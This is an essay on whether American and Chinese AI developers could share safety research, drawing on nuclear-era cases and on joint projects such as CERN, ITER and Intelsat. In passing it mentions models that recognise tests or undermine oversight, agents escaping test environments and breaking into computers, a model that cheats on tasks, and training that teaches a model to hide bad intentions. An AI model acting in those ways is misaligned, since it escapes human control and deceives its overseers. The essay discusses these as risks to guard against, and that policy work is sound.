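Chinese and American researchers have already agreed on a long list of safety problems to work on. Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, and a second meeting on May 18 and 19, 2026, led to an update. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the update, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office also took part. Nobody from CAISI, the American institute, or from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Z.ai is on the contributor list. The document is a scientific agenda and does not commit the companies to anything.

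The Consensus builds on the work of Bucknall and colleagues and uses the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers can share at little risk to themselves. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for customers. Its examples include:

- thresholds at which a risk from a model becomes unacceptable;
- filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data;
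- ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release;
- mechanisms in chips that could prove a developer is keeping its promises;
- shared systems for reporting incidents;
- common protocols for AI agents, so that others can identify them and communicate with them.

Filters that remove dangerous material from training data are a particularly good candidate, because they are easy to share and no developer benefits from training on that material. They also seem to work. In one experiment, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning that information later as models given safeguards after training. But a detailed filter for weapons instructions also shows which information is useful for making weapons, so developers would need to take some care over who sees it.

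The Consensus is more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues. It treats better tests for dangerous capabilities as a shared interest and says that progress may be critical within months. It is more cautious about methods for supervising AI more capable than people, because a company could use them to build systems that people could not otherwise monitor, which is another capability externality and a large one.

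The 2025 version dealt with assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds society's resilience to accidents and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It gives priority to three problems:

- misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks, sexual images and biological weapons;
- the safety of open-weight models;
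- tests and controls that still work when a model recognises a test or tries to undermine oversight.

A companion report covers the management of AI agents.

The contributors didn't agree on how to rank all this research, but they agreed that companies could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. More sharing would not have helped in those cases unless the companies also had stronger reasons to use what they knew.

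### How much Americans and Chinese write together

American and Chinese academics have cooperated for years without waiting for their governments. They wrote more than 46,000 joint papers on AI in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American researchers and has stayed ahead since, though their chart excludes the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

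More recent figures, which mostly cover AI as a whole, suggest that joint work has stopped growing quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a fourfold rise in joint American and Chinese AI publications from 2010 to 2021, but growth of only 2.1% in the last year. It links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* looked at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In 2025, 141 of its 5,290 papers (2.7%) had authors from both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before.

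*Whose fairness?* (2026) gives a newer count for research on bias in AI, which is part of safety research in the broad sense. It found 13 joint American and Chinese papers, while Americans wrote 29 with British researchers, 17 with Canadians and 14 with Germans. These numbers are small, and bias is a very different problem from controlling very capable systems, so the counts don't show that China has lost its lead as a partner in safety research overall.

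Chinese safety research is growing much faster than American. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a data page from the same Georgetown group, counts 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Over that period, output grew by 66% in the US and 365% in China. Tsinghua University in Beijing had more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation. According to the observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and the data omit work published only in Chinese. The totals are therefore estimates, and China's is probably too low. Still, the figures suggest that the US would get more in return for sharing now than it would have a few years ago.

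American and Chinese researchers also build on each other's work without writing papers together. WIRED found that 292 of the NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors used the transformer, a model design from Google, and that 63 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models. Sanctions could weaken these ties. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, causing an uproar among researchers, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

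All of this concerns research that its authors were willing to publish. It says little about whether companies would share what they keep secret.

### Sharing warnings but not technology

Because so much safety technology has other uses, RAND suggests that the US might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss procedures instead. The two countries could discuss frameworks for managing risk, incident reporting, how to run a safety institute, and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour become especially worrying. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading Chinese foreign-policy think tank, similarly argues that rivals should share terms, procedures and warnings, but not technology. Another Chinese expert, quoted in *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, wants talks to focus on high-risk issues such as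 cyberattacks and loss of control, and to set up incident reporting and early warning. She also cautions against using AI security as a reason to restrict scientific exchange.

This narrower kind of sharing can begin before the two sides trust each other, and the US might learn more than it teaches. When RAND published its commentary, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that Americans lacked. Talks also let experts get to know one another, which can make technical help possible later. As an example, RAND cites the American decision to share permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. For terms, the two sides could start from risks that both governments already recognise. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*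 (2025) looked for such risks by comparing official documents from both countries.

RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers will discover most American secrets anyway, a lead of a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. But a few months could be most of the current American lead. If so, each secret is more valuable to the US, but withholding a safety technique may gain very little time.

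Procedures are also hard to separate from technology. To apply a red line for biological weapons, testers have to measure what a model can do. If American and Chinese testers use different methods, the same model could be over the line in one country and under it in the other. An agreement on red lines is therefore weaker than it seems if the two governments refuse to discuss tests. Research on verification is technical too, so a strict ban would exclude it, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the better areas for cooperation. Two of their co-authors work at RAND, so opinion there probably varies.

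*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from Brookings, another American think tank, nearly reverses RAND's order. It recommends that each side feel free to share approaches and tools for a short list of narrowly defined technical risks, and that red lines wait until the two countries have built some trust. There is a good case for this order, because red lines are politically difficult when they restrict what a country may do, while a tool for a specific problem can be useful straight away.

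A warning without technology can also leave the recipient unable to prevent an accident. Suppose an American company discovers that its agents can break out of a type of test environment that Chinese companies also use. If it shared only a warning, the Chinese companies would know to be careful, but not how the agents got out or how to fix the flaw. Until they found out for themselves, their own agents might break into computers anywhere, including in the US. A repair for one piece of test software would do very little to make their models more capable, so the US would have good reason to share it, even though it is technology.

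## What did nuclear rivals share, and what did they withhold?

Governments faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion in one country could have started a war that spread to many others, so each nuclear power had an interest in the safety of its rivals' weapons. At various times the United States offered, shared or withheld things ranging from control of the whole technology to the design of a lock.

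### The Baruch Plan

The first and largest offer came on June 14, 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked a new United Nations commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority. His proposal, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), would bring the world's uranium and thorium under the Authority's control. The Authority would also run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, own what those plants produced, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and make radioactive tracers only under licence.

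Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully operate such a plant, anyone else operating one would be breaking the law, and inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because an agency that knew less than the countries it watched might not recognise misuse.

Most of this came from a report that advisers to the State Department had finished in March. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, that report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. He was worried about how quickly a country could build a bomb. He estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years, but that one that seized an Authority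 plant on its own soil might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

The order of steps favoured the US. It would disclose enough during the talks for other countries to understand the proposal, more after they had ratified a treaty, and the rest as the Authority took shape. It would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working and the punishments were in place. But one of the Authority's first tasks was to survey and take over the world's uranium, so other countries would have to accept this while the US still had its bombs.

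Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled home that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later condemned Baruch's plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly.

The Soviet position on inspection changed, according to papers from Stalin's files that David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. By November 9 Stalin had approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union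 and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Council.

A different order of steps would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his. But a scientific adviser who took part in the talks recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union had proposed something close to the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1947. He thought that agreement on similar principles in 1948 could have slowed the arms race considerably.

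*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The ten votes support that conclusion, but neither of the two governments that mattered most was willing to go without the bomb. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A plan to put AGI under one international body could easily run into Baruch's problem with the order of steps, because the leading country would want to see the controls working before it gave anything up, while the others would want its lead gone before they accepted controls.

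### Why the Soviet Union got a lock and China didn't

Smaller offers did better, as with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The earliest were simple combination locks and electromechanical switches. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had physical access to some of those weapons. US officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders would have been as dangerous to Americans as an American officer who did so. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described PALs in a public speech in Michigan.

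The US later refused comparable help to other countries. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why. Countries with more experience of nuclear safety have a mixed record of sharing their methods, although they would seem to have good reason to do so. Earlier explanations focused on the trouble that sharing could cause at home and the risk of helping someone else build better weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters.

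A Soviet engineer who knew that the Americans put coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), on their bombs, and roughly what the locks did, could design one without further help. Later PALs were much harder to copy. They sit deep inside the warhead, and some disable the warhead after several wrong codes. An engineer fitting one has to know how the warhead arms itself and how a thief might get around the lock.

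This creates two difficulties. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Technical conversation also exposes weapon designs, because the recipient has to describe its warhead to ask a useful question, and the helper can't answer fully without hinting at how it builds its own. Ding claims that engineers overcome both difficulties through regular contact, learning from each other in person and gradually building enough trust to discuss a safety problem without giving away secrets.

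He tests this on four cases, using interviews and archives.

| Recipient | Years | Safety technology | Contact between specialists | What the US did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Slight | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very limited | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared it |

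The Soviet case shows that hostile countries can share a simple method even when their engineers barely know each other. In the other three cases, the technology was complex, and the US shared it only where contact was regular.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might steal one. The US paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for guards, but did not share advanced permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Pakistani officials also distrusted the US and suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

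### The laboratory exchange with China

China asked for PALs as well, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), a memoir by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, toured China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s as a private citizen and brought back the request. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. This argument was weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and it counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. The argument was much stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not count as one.

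Chinese physicists visited Los Alamos in 1978, and some later spent long periods doing basic research there. In June 1990 five Americans saw the Chinese test site and several weapons laboratories. Hecker writes that their hosts let them in knowing that three of the five had ties to American intelligence. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Energy Department refused.

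Hecker visited the headquarters of China's weapons programme in October 1994. He and his colleagues had already concluded that its designers had put reliability first and left safety mostly to procedures. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at a single point. Hecker's hosts were interested in working on this kind of problem, but they also withheld information. During the week of the visit, China tested a nuclear device without telling the Americans.

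Hecker recommended starting with basic science, because scientists come to trust each other most easily there. He also recommended including warhead safety. The State Department approved an exchange but limited it to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies oversaw it. The two sides' steering groups began meeting in 1995, followed by workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

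The restrictions kept the Americans away from sensitive subjects and changed who took part. Civilian institutes joined on both sides, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with the scientists who designed China's warheads. Hecker had hoped that broader scientific work would build enough trust to discuss weapons safety later, which is almost exactly Ding's mechanism, but the exchange never got far enough to try it.

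### How the Cox Report ended it

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee began investigating the weapons laboratories too. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine warhead. Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* notes that the committee heard testimony on these losses at two hearings, in November and December, and that its record on them was much thinner than on the satellite companies.

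The Select Committee nevertheless told Congress that China had stolen information about the W-88, the neutron bomb and several other warheads. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. China broke off contact with the American laboratories, and officials in Washington discouraged anyone from restoring it.

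A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the head of the CIA in April 1999, confirmed that China had obtained secrets by spying and judged that they had probably speeded up parts of its weapons programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. How much they helped was disputed from the beginning. Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999) quotes John Spratt, a member of Cox's own committee, who called it "a reach" to say that the thefts had put Chinese designs on a par with American ones. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), scholars writing for Stanford University, found errors of fact and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report.

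The joint projects can't have been the source of the W-88 leak, because the CIA learned of it in 1995 and the first workshop was in 1996. The dates don't rule out the earlier visits, but Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. The Jeremiah panel also urged the government to weigh the safety value of scientific contact before cutting it off, but Congress ignored this advice.

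The better argument against the exchange, though not the one that ended it, is that China used open scientific contact to improve its weapons programme. Danny Stillman, who joined the 1990 visit and went back nine times, came away with a harder view of his hosts. He said in Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* that China had collected papers, data and people from open science and built its atomic technology "one graduate student at a time". Hecker, who still believes the exchange was right, thinks the Chinese cared less about particular weapons than about how American laboratories trained people, checked computer codes against experiments and organised research. China then rebuilt its weapons programme along those lines.

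This is a problem for applying Ding's theory. Engineers pass on tacit knowledge through regular contact, but when they work together for years they can't limit what they learn to safety. The Americans learned a good deal too and got their first close look at a secretive weapons programme, but they lost that access in 1999.

China's weapons scientists had begun working with Russia's in 1992, and by 1994 Hecker suspected that Russia had already helped with PALs. The partnership was still active in 2020 and, as far as open sources show, dealt mainly with weapons science, whereas the Americans had tried to concentrate on security. By refusing China a safety device, the US may have left this work to a less cautious supplier.

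Attempts to restart the exchange failed because the two sides could not agree on how to describe their earlier cooperation. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that it had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would have accepted "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose relatives began to think their achievements were stolen, and the general would not compromise.

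Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics, Americans helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Even this cooperation has now largely stopped at the official level. Chinese and American specialists met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue, which NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host it, describes as a rare opportunity.

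### What the Soviet Union and Russia allowed

Americans and Russians had a better start because they had already measured the force of each other's nuclear tests. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they left the treaty unratified for years. American officials doubted that they could detect violations from abroad, since the same explosion produces stronger or weaker tremors depending on the surrounding rock.

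In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other bring instruments to a live nuclear test. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on September 14. The most direct method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides could then compare the result with their readings from distant seismometers.

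A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up signals that reveal the bomb's design, so the detailed rules that the two governments signed in 1990 let the host country install devices to block those signals. The visitors would learn the size of the explosion and as little as possible about the bomb. Many proposals for checking commitments about AI also aim to confirm what was agreed while revealing as little else as possible. The 1974 treaty entered into force in December 1990.

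American and Soviet weapons scientists also met through the experiment. After the Soviet Union broke up, its laboratories ran short of money, and Americans worried that warheads, nuclear material or unpaid experts might go missing. Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, and the scientists began working together directly. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement of December 1994, they shared unclassified methods of protecting warheads from accident and theft. For example, specialists could discuss how well a container withstands fire without describing the warhead inside. Ding finds that the US shared complex technology in this case.

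Russia and its former enemies also opened their airspace. Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, each member could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of another member's territory at short notice, up to an annual quota. Officials from the host country could inspect the aircraft and its cameras and join the flight. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which helped countries without spy satellites the most.

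The Open Skies Treaty eventually had 34 members. The US left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, after the remaining members declined to guarantee that they would not share their photographs with the US. The treaty still exists, but without the two countries whose rivalry inspired it. Its inspection system worked and its demands were modest, but it lasted between the two countries only as long as both wanted it.

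### Was it the technology, the danger or the politics?

Ding's theory fits his four cases, but so does the risk of proliferation. A government could have made all four decisions by considering only how much the recipient's weapons might improve. A basic lock could not have made Soviet bombs more powerful. Russia had inherited the experience of 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 in the US, so its designers had little to learn from discussing safety. China had carried out about 45 tests and had much more to learn. Pakistan had even less experience, and there were also legal obstacles to helping it.

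Political difficulty explains the cases less well. Officials publicly disclosed PALs to the Soviet Union at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. Pakistan became an American ally after September 2001, which should have made helping it easier to defend at home, but the US still held back the complex devices. But politics mattered a great deal in the Chinese case. The killings in Tiananmen Square in 1989 postponed the first American group visit to the test site by a year, and the Cox Report ended the exchange after a decade of largely careful work.

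The explanations may work together. Hecker says that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. These proliferation fears kept contact narrow, so the specialists had no way to build the trust that sharing complex technology requires. A better test of Ding's theory would be whether the US would share a complex device with a country that had an advanced arsenal but almost no contact with American engineers. None of his four cases fits that description.

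### Are AI safety methods simple locks or complex ones?

Some AI safety lessons can be shared in a sentence, such as the warning that training can teach a model to hide bad intentions, or the advice to keep texts about biological weapons out of training data. Any competent developer could act on either. An American company that wanted its Chinese rivals to know such things could announce them publicly, as McNaughton did, without a treaty or even a meeting.

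The methods that determine how a frontier model behaves are probably closer to the later PALs. Suppose a Chinese company finds that its new model cheats on tasks and asks an American company for help. The American company would want to see the training data, scoring rules and records of the training run, which are among a developer's best-kept secrets. Its suggestions would reveal something about how it trains its own models. By Ding's reasoning, neither company would discuss the problem in much depth with strangers.

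A written description of a lock is of little use without a workshop and people who can build the lock, but a developer can send working code that runs the same day. Code therefore carries some of the know-how that nuclear engineers had to pass on in person, so sharing a fairly complicated AI method might require less contact than sharing an equally complicated lock. But the recipient can also take the code apart, adapt it and pass it on, and nobody can get it back.

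Permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, don't make a bomb more destructive, but some AI safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful. Proliferation risk should therefore weigh more heavily in decisions about sharing AI safety methods than it did for PALs. RAND argues for early contact between experts and cites the Soviet Union in 1962, but a speech was enough to convey the idea of PALs then. The Russian laboratories of the 1990s support RAND's argument better.

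The leading Chinese AI companies are closer in experience to the Russian weapons designers of 1994 than to China's weapons designers of that year. A rival only a few months behind has less to learn from any one secret, but it also needs to learn less to catch up.

The nuclear experts all worked for governments or their contractors, so a single letter from the State Department could start talks between three American laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for companies. A government can forbid them to share a method, but it needs the company's consent to share one unless it has the legal power to compel disclosure. The company will consider its customers and competitors as well as national security, so it may refuse where a government laboratory would have agreed.

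American and Chinese AI researchers already work together, which gives them one advantage over weapons scientists from rival countries, who hardly met before 1978. But much of this contact is between academics, and the engineers who could help with a misbehaving frontier model mostly work at companies that don't discuss their training methods with outsiders.

Contact between rivals also takes time to lead to joint work. The first joint projects between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began 19 years after the first Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos. AI developers release new models every few months. If they started talking only after a serious accident, they could exchange warnings and simple methods at once, but anything that depended on trust would come several generations of models too late.

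## What do CERN, ITER, the space station, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project show?

The nuclear laboratories exchanged some methods, but each country kept its own weapons programme. In other fields, countries have gone further and run joint projects. The best-known are CERN, a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; the International Space Station; Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites; and the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, and *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests Intelsat as a model for building AGI. The public contest that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)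 was a looser kind of collaboration, but it is relevant because its openness made people trust a security technology more.

| Case | Who joined and who didn't | Votes and costs | What members had to share | Value at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN (1954) | 12 European founders, 24 members by 2024; no Russian institutes since then | One vote each; cash, by national income | Results, with everybody | Scientific prestige | A leading physics laboratory |
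| ITER (2006) | EU, US, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea | Unanimity on major decisions; EU pays 5/11, others 1/11 each, mostly in parts | Know-how, with members | Energy, decades away | Start moved from 2016 to 2034 |
| Space station (1998) | US, Russia, Japan, Canada, 11 European states; not China | Consensus under US leadership; each pays for its own modules | Data needed to run it safely | Prestige, military uses of space technology | Crews aboard since 2000 |
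| Intelsat (1964) | US and allies, later over 100 countries; Soviet bloc had its own system | By use: US about 60%, later at most 40% | Inventions and data, with members | Large market, some military use | Worldwide service by 1969, private since 2001 |
| Human Genome Project (1990) | US, UK, France, Germany, Japan, China; the company Celera competed | Main funders set the terms; each country paid its own laboratories | DNA sequences, with everybody | Drugs, tests and patents | Free human genome by 2003 |
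| AES contest (1997) | Open to all | US standards agency decided; entrants worked unpaid | Complete designs, with everybody | Security of data worldwide | A global standard |

### CERN and the end of its work with Russia

CERN's founders wanted to restore Europe's scientific standing after the Second World War and get its states to work together peacefully, according to CERN (2017). The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members pay mostly in cash, so the laboratory can hire its own engineers and choose its own suppliers.

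CERN's members give up little by being open, because high-energy physics has hardly any direct military or commercial use. The discovery of the Higgs boson particle at CERN in 2012 led to a Nobel Prize but not to a weapon or a product. CERN could therefore also work with its members' rivals. It made its first formal agreement with Soviet institutes in 1967. Decades later, Russian partners supplied detector parts made from more than a million brass shell casings taken from the Soviet navy's wartime stocks.

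CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. CERN (2023) announced that it would let its cooperation agreements with Belarus lapse in June 2024 and those with Russia that November. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that this affected about 500 scientists in a community of around 17,000, and that about 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories to continue their work. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts the lost Russian contribution at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment. CERN's research director thought that in most cases colleagues had taken over the Russians' knowledge and tasks.

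CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia. The institute has 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Some physicists wanted CERN to end this agreement too, because the institute works with dozens of Russian organisations under sanctions. Others wanted to maintain contact for after the war. For now, existing projects can continue, but the two laboratories can't start new ones.

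CERN's ban on military research made its collaboration with Russia possible, and that collaboration lasted through the second half of the Cold War. The ban didn't protect the collaboration later, because the objection was to the Russian government's war and the institutes that supported it. Nobody had accused the Russians of doing anything military at CERN.

### Seven partners building one reactor

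ITER has more rivals among its members than any of the other projects. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested joint work on fusion to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and in 2006 seven partners signed the agreement to build the reactor. They hope to show that fusion can release ten times as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. Every partner has access to the project's results but may use them only for peaceful purposes.

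All seven members want their own companies to learn how to build a reactor, so they contribute mostly parts instead of cash. They even divided up single components. Europe and Japan each made about half of the largest magnets, and six partners produced superconducting wire for them. This spreads know-how, but it makes the project hard to manage. The central organisation can't simply replace a supplier that a government has chosen, and huge parts from different continents have to fit together to within millimetres. In the early 2020s, engineers discovered that sections of the steel vessel didn't match well enough to weld and that cooling pipes had cracked, and the repairs took years.

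The partners originally expected to switch ITER on in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to begin research in 2034, at an extra cost of €5 billion. Nobody knows the full cost, because partners don't have to disclose what they spend on their parts. Common estimates exceed €20 billion, about four times the original figure. In 2018 an American official put the cost at $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

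Some of ITER's delays and cost overruns would probably have happened anyway. The US built the National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory, without dividing the work among foreign governments, and it still finished years late at about three times its first budget. Contributions in kind slowed ITER down, but they also made it hard to break up. A partner that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and the others would struggle to replace its parts. Russia still delivered a magnet nine metres across in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

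### A station that neither side could run alone

The International Space Station made its partners even more dependent on each other. The US invited Russia to join in 1993, when Russia had long experience with space stations but very little money. American officials also hoped that the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in 1998.

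The space station agreement lets the partners share the station without sharing much technology. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and applies its own law inside them. Partners exchange the data they need to make the modules work together, but can restrict its use. They trade services to avoid paying each other. The station is for peaceful purposes only, though each partner decides what counts as peaceful in its own modules.

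Russian engines provide most of the thrust that keeps the space station in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian side. From 2011, when the US retired the Space Shuttle, until 2020, when the American company SpaceX began carrying crews, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets. Dependence kept the partners together, but it also gave Russia a monopoly that let it raise the price of a seat to about $90 million.

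Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of its space agency publicly asked who would stop the space station from falling on the US or Europe if cooperation ended. But Russia and the US both had people on board, and neither could easily operate the station without the other. In July 2022 they agreed to fly each other's crew members for free, and in 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028. Europe ended its partnership with Russia on a Mars mission in 2022. The rover was still on the ground, so Europe didn't have the same reason to continue.

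China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. A 2011 American law forbids NASA to work directly with China without special permission, largely because of worries about espionage. The restriction may have protected some American technology, but it didn't stop China from building its own station, which it completed in 2022.

### Intelsat and the American lead

Intelsat's members had to share control of a business, whereas each space station partner could keep control of its own part. In the early 1960s the US was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a network alone, but MacAskill and Hadshar find that it chose to involve other countries without much pressure from them. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries. The likely alternative was a private monopoly under the telephone company AT&T, whose planned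 satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with foreign partners.

The US kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested in the satellites and paid to use them, in return for a share of the income and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

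Each country's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites, which members estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The US began with about 60% and could never have less than 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the US needed some European support. To prevent deadlock, the 12.5% threshold fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts and launches if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The US could then pass a decision with those three countries even if all of Europe objected. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

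European governments accepted these terms because they couldn't yet build a rival system and because the US promised to renegotiate. Europe's position was stronger by the time members began signing the definitive agreements in 1971. These took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from Comsat by 1979 and set out a procedure for starting separate regional systems. The US had given up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

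The members shared ground stations much more freely than rockets, which resemble long-range missiles. Armed forces also ran their own classified satellites. The US controlled launches, and when France and Germany needed one for their Symphonie satellites, it insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane.

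The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Even so, the US and Soviet governments relied on each other's satellites for their emergency hotline, which from 1978 ran over both an Intelsat satellite and a Soviet one.

Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. It then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and the US had much less motive to support it after the Cold War ended. Its members privatised it in 2001. By then it had achieved most of what the US wanted. But the American lead in satellites had given other countries a reason to accept American terms, and a lead of a few months in AI would give China much less reason to do so.

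### How the Human Genome Project made its members publish

The Human Genome Project also produced data of great commercial value, but its leaders gave it away. Laboratories in several countries divided up the genome, and each country paid for its own work. Under American rules from 1992, researchers could keep data private for six months while they checked it and considered patents.

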